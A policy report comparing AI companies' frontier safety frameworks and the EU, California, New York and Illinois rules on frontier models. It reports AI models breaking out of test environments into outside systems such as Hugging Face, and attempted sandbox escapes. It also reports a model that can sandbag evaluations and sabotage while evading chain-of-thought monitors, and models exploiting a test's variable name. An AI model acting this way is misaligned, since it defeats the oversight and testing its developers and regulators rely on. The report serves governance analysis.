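OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a much lower threshold for harm than its Preparedness Framework. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. An attack that killed 200 people would qualify, but the deaths alone would not meet the Preparedness Framework's definition.

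The new framework has three tiers of capability. For cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, the second and third tiers mostly repeat the High and Critical thresholds. The framework also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, so persuasion returned to OpenAI's formal risk assessment a year after the company removed it. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and has set no tiers for it.

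In this framework, OpenAI says it considers both the probability and the scale of harm before accepting residual risk. The 50-death figure defines which risks OpenAI must assess, but the framework sets no maximum acceptable probability for such an event.

### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

The halt rule was first tested in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI stopped only the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls.

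During a test of its hacking ability, another unreleased OpenAI model had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response to both events. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It separated risky work from the internet and extended its monitoring. Staff are expected to stop an activity if monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

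Further tests confirmed the suspicion. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Some answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that took over a computer when a browser opened a web file. It also combined several flaws in a well-defended operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user account.

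OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and released it on 3 September. At first, OpenAI let only a small group of testers use it for advanced cybersecurity work. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI added classifiers as a backup because a determined attacker can keep trying after a refusal.

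The second danger was that Astra might attack something on its own. To test for this, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment, where they could avoid the task by breaking into the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

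The system card also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. The monitors read a model's "chain of thought", the intermediate reasoning it writes before it answers, and Astra is better at controlling what appears there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform in evaluations without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage. OpenAI had therefore come to rely more on monitoring while its evidence that monitoring works had weakened, though it found Astra less likely than Sol to break the rules.

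Whether OpenAI followed its halt rule is debatable. The company slowed its work considerably and publicly described new safeguards, which could count as specifying them. But it never fully stopped developing Astra, and it released the model before adding a general standard for Critical systems to the framework. In 2025 it had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

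Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run and said the company was still working on a framework to codify its practices. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new Preparedness Framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team, whose staff apply the rules, in July. OpenAI denies this.

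### How a test score becomes a rating

Astra's biology rating was still precautionary. OpenAI ran four tests for the High threshold and set a warning score for each, based on how well human experts did. Astra often refused to answer, so OpenAI also calculated a score with every refusal counted as a success.

| Test of laboratory knowledge | Warning score | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
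|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten practical knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The third test has 60 questions. Astra's score of 63.3 percent means 38 correct answers, and the adjusted score adds 16 refusals to make 54. Astra is below the warning score with 38 correct answers and above it with 54. OpenAI cautiously assumed that Astra could have answered all the refused questions correctly. It concluded that Astra was above the warning score on three of the four tests and should have High safeguards, but noted that laboratory trials with human participants might eventually change this conclusion.

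For the Critical threshold, OpenAI used four other tests in which a model predicts the results of laboratory experiments, such as how mutations change a protein's function. Astra did not reach the warning score on any of them. OpenAI set several of these warning scores with the help of a survey of 14 experts and called them preliminary.

It also retired an older test in which a model had to pick, from five candidates, the protein that binds to a target. Some versions of the model had inferred that only one answer was right from a variable name in the test software that contained "single_true".

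### Google DeepMind adds an earlier level

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, though some comparisons still describe version 3.0, from September 2025. A Critical Capability Level remains the point at which a model could pose severe risk without additional safeguards. The levels cover weapons, cyberattacks, machine-learning research and, since version 3.0, harmful manipulation, meaning the ability to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

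In version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) narrowed the definitions to the threats it thought needed the strictest treatment, and added an explicit decision on whether a model's risk is acceptable. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* adds Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. These levels trigger assessment and proportionate safeguards when a risk is significant but below the critical level.

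The same article describes a higher security standard for misuse risks, called Security Level 2+, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to RAND's second level. Under the earlier framework, the developer had promised little until a model reached a critical level, so both changes make the response start sooner.

### Meta, xAI, Amazon and Microsoft

The table compares the 2025 versions of four more frameworks from METR's list of twelve. xAI's version is its revised Risk Management Framework of August 2025.

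| | Risks covered | Trigger | Response | Who decides | Treatment of rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Critical: the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. High: it gives significant help towards one | Critical: stop development. High: no release until safeguards lower the risk | Senior leaders | The critical level excludes dangers that other tools already make possible |
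| xAI | Malicious use, loss of control | The model answers at least 1 in 20 restricted weapons questions, or lies in at least half of the cases in an honesty test | Add safeguards until the model is within the limits for deployment | Designated "risk owners" | The numerical limits do not depend on rivals' models |
| Amazon | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research | Material help to attackers beyond publicly available tools, or full automation of AI research | No deployment without adequate safeguards | Senior leaders | Public tools set the baseline for weapons and cyberattacks |
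| Microsoft | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | A high or critical rating in capability tests | Lower the risk to medium or below, or pause | Executive officers or their delegates | Counts help beyond existing tools, including models anyone can download |

xAI's limits are the easiest for an outsider to check, because they are numbers on named tests. They are also lenient. If a model answers 1 in 20 restricted questions, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 versions of a question has a 64 percent chance of at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰). In the honesty test, called MASK, a model can lie in 49 percent of cases and still pass. A precise limit helps only if the number reflects a tolerable amount of harm, and nothing in these two tests connects a score to the probability of a catastrophe.

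Microsoft has since drafted rules for how its models should behave. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reported in September that the draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task if the only way to complete it is to work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and intended a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code applies to models at any level of ability, whereas Microsoft uses its 2025 framework to assess how dangerous a model's abilities are.

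### The competitor clause

OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

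There is a reasonable case for such a clause. If attackers can already get what they want from a rival's model, strict safeguards at OpenAI protect few people, and their false alarms interrupt legitimate users, including those who defend computer systems. A careful company that paused for a long time could also lose customers and influence to a less careful one. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" even from the short pauses of August 2026.

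The argument depends on how attackers behave, as an invented example shows. Suppose five developers offer equally dangerous models and an attacker tries each of them once. One developer's safeguards stop 90 percent of attempts and the other four stop 99 percent, and each attempt is independent. The attacker's chance of getting through somewhere is:

- 1 − 0.90 × 0.99⁴ = 13.5 percent with the original safeguards
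- 1 − 0.90 × 0.91 × 0.99³ = 20.5 percent if one careful developer drops to 91 percent
- 1 − 0.90 × 0.91⁴ = 38.3 percent if all four do

Every developer that drops to 91 percent is still more protective than the worst one, yet the attacker's chance of success nearly triples. If the attacker could always succeed with the weakest model, relaxing the safeguards on the other four would add no risk. OpenAI's condition on overall risk should prevent the change in the first case and permit it in the second. But OpenAI judges this itself, and it does not quantify "meaningfully".

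The requirement to stay more protective than the rival prevents two developers that both adopt it from repeatedly undercutting each other. However, a third developer without such a rule can still lead both to weaken their protections to just above its own level.

Confirming what a rival has done is also difficult. A company can test a competitor's public model, but it cannot see all the monitoring the competitor uses or how well it guards the weights. If OpenAI held itself to "rigorously confirm", it might rarely be able to use the clause.

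It may not need to, because elsewhere in the same framework the Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. A rival's weak safeguards can therefore affect an ordinary release decision, and that passage does not require a public acknowledgement. A rival's release can also affect decisions at Amazon and Microsoft, since their baselines include whatever tools are already available. OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares a model with the tools of 2021, so a rival's later release cannot change that baseline.

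OpenAI defended the release of Astra by citing its own safeguards, not a rival's model. Anthropic had excluded rivals' language models from its baseline in 2023, but the second version of its policy, in October 2024, allowed for a similar loosening of its safeguards.

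## From 2024: the European Union makes risk limits a legal duty

Under the company frameworks, each developer set its own limits, and no outside authority could punish it for exceeding them. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, created such an authority. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks or face fines, and California has since adopted similar duties. But it is still largely up to each developer to propose how much risk may remain.

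### The line at 10²⁵

The *Article 51* and *Article 52* pages of the European Commission, the EU's executive, give the Act's classification rules as of 27 July 2026. The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which usually means models with "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has them. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold because of its capabilities or reach. The Act presumes a large reach once a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

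Under the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a systemic risk can come from effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if the harm can spread at scale. This definition covers much more than the mass-casualty events in most company frameworks.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue at the same time that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025) explains that the argument has to rest on the model's capabilities, so adding filters to a dangerous model would presumably not be enough. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it gives new reasons.

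Because the definition compares a model with the most advanced ones, the argument should become easier to win as the model ages. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations was near the frontier in 2023 and may now be far behind it. The Commission can also amend the threshold as technology advances, but the July 2026 text still sets it at 10²⁵ operations.

All providers of general-purpose models must document them, inform the companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. For models with systemic risk, *Article 55* also requires providers to evaluate the model, including by attacking it, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. Neither set of duties specifies how much risk is acceptable.

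### The Code of Practice, step by step

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out the details. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary and gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. A developer that does not sign has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

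The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A signatory first writes a safety framework, much like the ones companies already had, and sends it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The framework must be ready at least two weeks before the model's release.

The developer then identifies the risks. Every signatory must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, such as threats to fundamental rights, and decide whether they are systemic.

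For each risk, the developer builds scenarios of how the model could lead to harm. It tests the model, studies similar ones and estimates how probable and how severe the harm would be. These estimates need not be numerical. The developer also needs independent outside evaluators, unless it can show that the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or it cannot find anyone qualified.

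The developer must then define risk tiers, which resemble capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and at least one must lie above the model's present level. For risks outside the list of four, the developer may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

It then applies a safety margin, which allows for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. Suppose a developer sets its second tier for cyberattacks at 60 percent on a hacking test. It thinks better prompting could add 8 points to its testers' score, and new tools could add 7 more after release. With a margin of 15 points, the tier begins at 45 percent in practice. A model that scores 50 percent therefore needs the second tier's safeguards, although its score alone would put it in the first.

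A signatory may keep developing, releasing or using the model only if it judges each risk, and all the risks together, to be acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. Companies made a similar promise in Seoul, but now they must also give their reasoning to a regulator. By the day of release, the developer must send the AI Office a report with test results, safeguards and its reasons for accepting the risk. If the Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the full report can be up to 15 business days late. The public may see only summaries.

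After release, the developer keeps monitoring the model and reports serious incidents. The deadline for reporting an incident runs from the day the developer learns that its model was, or probably was, involved.

| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
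| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

So the developer chooses the tiers, the margin and the acceptable level of risk, and has to justify them. The AI Office can challenge the justification, for example by arguing that a tier can't be measured as written or that a margin ignores known faults in the tests. It can also examine the model itself. But unlike British nuclear regulators, it has no numerical limit to enforce, because neither the Act nor the Code sets a maximum level of risk. OpenAI used that freedom in its Frontier Governance Framework, which sets no maximum probability for the incidents it covers.

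Current risk estimates are unreliable, which is a good reason to keep probabilities of catastrophe out of the law. This is a weaker reason for letting developers define all their own risk tiers, since the AI Office could publish a minimum set and let developers add to it.

### Who signed and who refused

The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, had 26 names. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in full, as did the European developers Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says most of the relevant providers have signed and are implementing the Code.

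Some signatories had doubts. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, wrote that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe, and objected to possible departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic already had frameworks with thresholds and safeguards. Much of the safety chapter therefore committed them to documenting for a regulator what they said they were already doing.

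xAI signed only the safety chapter. It supported the part on safety but thought the rest harmful to innovation, and it called the copyright provisions overreach. It therefore has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The large Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, were also missing from the first list of signatories. Companies that refuse to sign must still follow the Act, so Meta has to assess and reduce systemic risks without an agreed method for proving that it has done so.

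### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them took effect a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began.

The digital omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that the Commission proposed in November 2025, did not delay any of this. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that the omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content showing people without their consent. Those rules are mostly about how people use AI. The consolidated text shows no omnibus amendment to the articles on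 the 10²⁵ line and notification.

The AI Office can now demand documents, test a model and require its developer to reduce the risks. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, the office can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in serious cases, but prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues".

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission, when testing a model, ask for its weights and every level of access that the developer's own staff have. The Commission can order the developer to switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the evaluation. It may appoint outside experts after checking whether they have had contracts with the developer over at least the previous 12 months. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin if there is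 a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. The developer gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings before the Commission can fine it.

According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the maximum fine for a model provider is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 percent limit applies above a turnover of €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. For a company with a turnover of €50 million, the maximum is €15 million, or 30 percent of its turnover, although the Commission has to keep fines proportionate.

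The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) counts more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. A Commission spokesman said most of the questions were about safety and copyright (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

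OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing, and Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had gained access to three outside organisations in tests that should have kept them away from real systems. After these incidents, on 11 September, the spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

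Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily. In October, Constantin (2026) wrote in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews, that the AI Office had found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. A month later, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised the further questions: how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

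The Commission has not announced any findings or fines. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Any case would face the Act's exemption for research. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act does not cover models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. Both incidents happened in testing, so lawyers doubt that the Act applies. The exemption does not cover testing "in real-world conditions", but the Act's definition of that phrase describes a planned trial and does not fit an escape well.

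The Commission could rely on Article 55, which covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its release and use. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could also cite the Code that OpenAI and Anthropic signed, under which they may continue developing a model only if its risks are acceptable. Neither argument is certain to succeed, and if both fail, the Act has a serious gap, because the models that broke out this summer did their damage before any customer could use them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, nevertheless considers the existing rules adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

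Staffing may constrain the AI Office as much as the law does. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, has complained that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports his remark, along with a New York Times finding that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation.

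### The wish for European models

Those fears have influenced the rules since 2023. The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, had no separate rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament added some in June 2023, after the success of ChatGPT. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of these models follow codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first.

Two young companies, Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, featured heavily in the debate. They were Europe's best-known hopes for a rival to OpenAI, and both lobbied against strict rules for models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become an adviser to Mistral and held shares in it, argued that the Act could kill the company.

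The December 2023 deal gave both sides something. The duties were binding, as the Parliament wanted, but the heavier ones began at 10²⁵ operations, a level no European model was known to have reached. A code of practice would fill in the details, which preserved part of the three governments' idea. Two months later, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, and some members of the Parliament complained that they had made concessions for a supposed defender of European independence that was now working with an American company.

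The exemptions also help European developers, several of which publish their models' weights. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) shows that developers of free open-source models don't have to supply technical documentation to the authorities or to companies that build on the models. These developers still need a copyright policy and a training summary, and they lose the exemptions if their model has systemic risk.

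A European company that adapts someone else's model usually avoids these duties too. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, it becomes the provider of a new model only if the adaptation uses more than about a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, that is 1.2 × 10²⁵, far more than fine-tuning normally takes.

At the same time, the EU is paying for computers that would take European models over the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. In February 2025 the Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. At the chip speed in the Commission's worked example, one gigafactory would perform that many operations in under two and a half days. The Commission also wants established industries to use more AI. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna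 Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy*, Virkkunen said the goal was to make businesses more competitive.

Critics say the rules hold back the developers this money is meant to help. In July 2025, more than 40 European chief executives, including Mistral's Arthur Mensch, asked the Commission to pause parts of the Act for two years. Lawyers, evaluators and reports cost a start-up a larger share of its revenue than they cost a large American company with billions in sales. The maximum fine, which is at least €15 million for any firm, also weighs more on a small one.

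A well-funded start-up can now afford to train a model that crosses the 10²⁵-operation line. On the same assumptions about chips, the training would take about 5.6 million chip-hours and cost $11 million at an illustrative price of $2 an hour, not counting experiments and salaries. A company that used a tenth of that compute in December 2023 and increased it fourfold each year, the usual rate, would have crossed the line within 20 months.

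The defenders reply that the heaviest duties apply to very few companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese. Foreign developers must meet the same rules to sell in the EU, so the rules don't put European firms at a disadvantage in their home market. The Future Society, the French safety centre CeSIA and Pour Demain went further, arguing in an open letter to EU leaders (summarised in Uuk's November newsletter) that full enforcement would benefit European companies. They also wanted the EU to check developers' claims about compute and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves.

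For now, the defenders have the better case. Mistral signed the Code within weeks of asking for a pause, which suggests that it could accept the safety chapter. Europe's shortage of capital and computing power is also a more obvious reason for its distance from the frontier than duties that nobody could enforce until August 2026. The critics' case will get stronger if the threshold stays at 10²⁵ while training becomes cheaper. The Commission could prevent that by raising the threshold, but it would then miss smaller models that better methods have made dangerous.

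## From 2024: California, New York and the dispute over state law

In August 2024, the month the EU's AI Act entered into force, California's legislature passed a bill that would have regulated many of the developers covered by the Act in their home state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder law, which New York and Illinois have largely copied. Meanwhile, the federal government has tried to override state rules on AI.

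### SB 1047 and the veto

Senate Bill 1047 covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It would have prohibited developers from releasing such a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks. Developers would also have had to undergo yearly outside audits and be able to shut their models down promptly, as Moses explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). Operators of computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were and be able to cut off the training of an advanced model, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

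The rule on unreasonable risk would have let a court decide that a developer's own threshold was too lax. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists developer liability among the bill's most controversial provisions.

In the California Governor's Office's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security". The Hill quoted him as writing that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), he also complained that the bill ignored whether people used a model in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

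Newsom's objection about size is a fair criticism of compute thresholds. But the law he signed a year later uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and reserves most of its duties for companies with large revenues. He was probably more concerned about how much SB 1047 required.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. In June 2025 they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which outlined a "trust but verify" approach in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and the government checks their claims. State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, built his next bill around transparency.

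### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A well-funded start-up with a very capable model but little revenue therefore has to report incidents and publish basic facts about its model, but does not need a safety framework.

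The compute count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer that uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for initial training and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning reaches a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ and crosses the threshold during the second stage.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done at least one of the following:

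- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

These conditions seem to exclude an attack on a hospital network in which a criminal directs a model step by step, however many patients die, because a human was overseeing the attack. The definition also gives a number for severity but not for probability, so a "material" risk could be one in ten or one in ten thousand. The law only requires the developer to have a way of dealing with such a risk, and does not forbid the release of a model that carries it.

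A large developer must describe that method in a safety framework, which covers how it sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased weights. It must publish the framework, follow it and review it every year. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. SB 53 covers internal use explicitly, whereas the EU's exemption for research leaves some doubt about whether EU law covers models before release.

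Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

The law also protects whistleblowers, but only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments that narrowed who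 qualifies. An engineer outside the safety staff can still use California's general whistleblower law to report a violation, but it would be little help in reporting a danger that breaks no rule. Many dangers can break no rule when a developer writes its own limits.

### Binding promises, chosen by the developer

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, report an incident or comply with its own framework, which makes the promises in that framework enforceable.

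The state still doesn't choose what developers promise. Suppose one company's framework commits it to stop training when a model reaches a certain threshold, while another's commits it to "consider appropriate measures". If both companies continue training past the threshold, the attorney general has a clear case against the first and hardly any against the second, which gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording. A developer can also drop a promise, as Anthropic did with its pause rule in 2026. SB 53 requires the developer to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the justification.

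OpenAI presents its Frontier Governance Framework as the document that meets California's requirements. The halt rule is in its separate Preparedness Framework, so it is unclear whether the attorney general could enforce that rule.

The penalty is small compared with the cost of keeping a serious promise. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 idle chips cost $960,000 a day, so the maximum fine for one violation is about the cost of pausing for a day. Unlike the EU's fines, it does not rise with a company's turnover. Large developers probably worry more about bad publicity and the ban on materially misleading statements about compliance than about the fine.

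Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* observes that much of SB 53 codifies what major companies already claimed to do. A careful company still benefits if its less careful rivals must do the same. But the legislature weakened the bill to get it passed. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

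SB 53 is also meant to support AI development in California. It creates a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, but this provision takes effect only if the state funds it.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Like SB 1047, it would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, as IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The final version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, dropped the ban. It also cut the penalties by 90% and adopted California's revenue threshold, according to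 Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) goes beyond California's law in places. A developer must describe its methods "in detail", and a new office in the Department of Financial Services receives the reports. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this office can make rules, so New York may be able to demand more precise frameworks without passing another law.

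Illinois added outside audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies.

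| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration in 2027, frameworks and audits in 2028 |
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Large developers | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Same | Same |
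| Safety framework | Publish and follow | Publish and follow, with details | Publish and follow |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff who handle safety incidents | No separate protection in the act | Staff who handle safety incidents |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

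The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the act, which requires developers to follow their own frameworks. An auditor could therefore approve a company that has kept to very lenient thresholds. Latham & Watkins expect a shortage of qualified auditors, since financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence.

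### The first year of SB 53

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report of 10 November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) examine how California should put SB 53 into practice. They present the law as a response to the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues described, because lawmakers can use companies' disclosures to write better rules.

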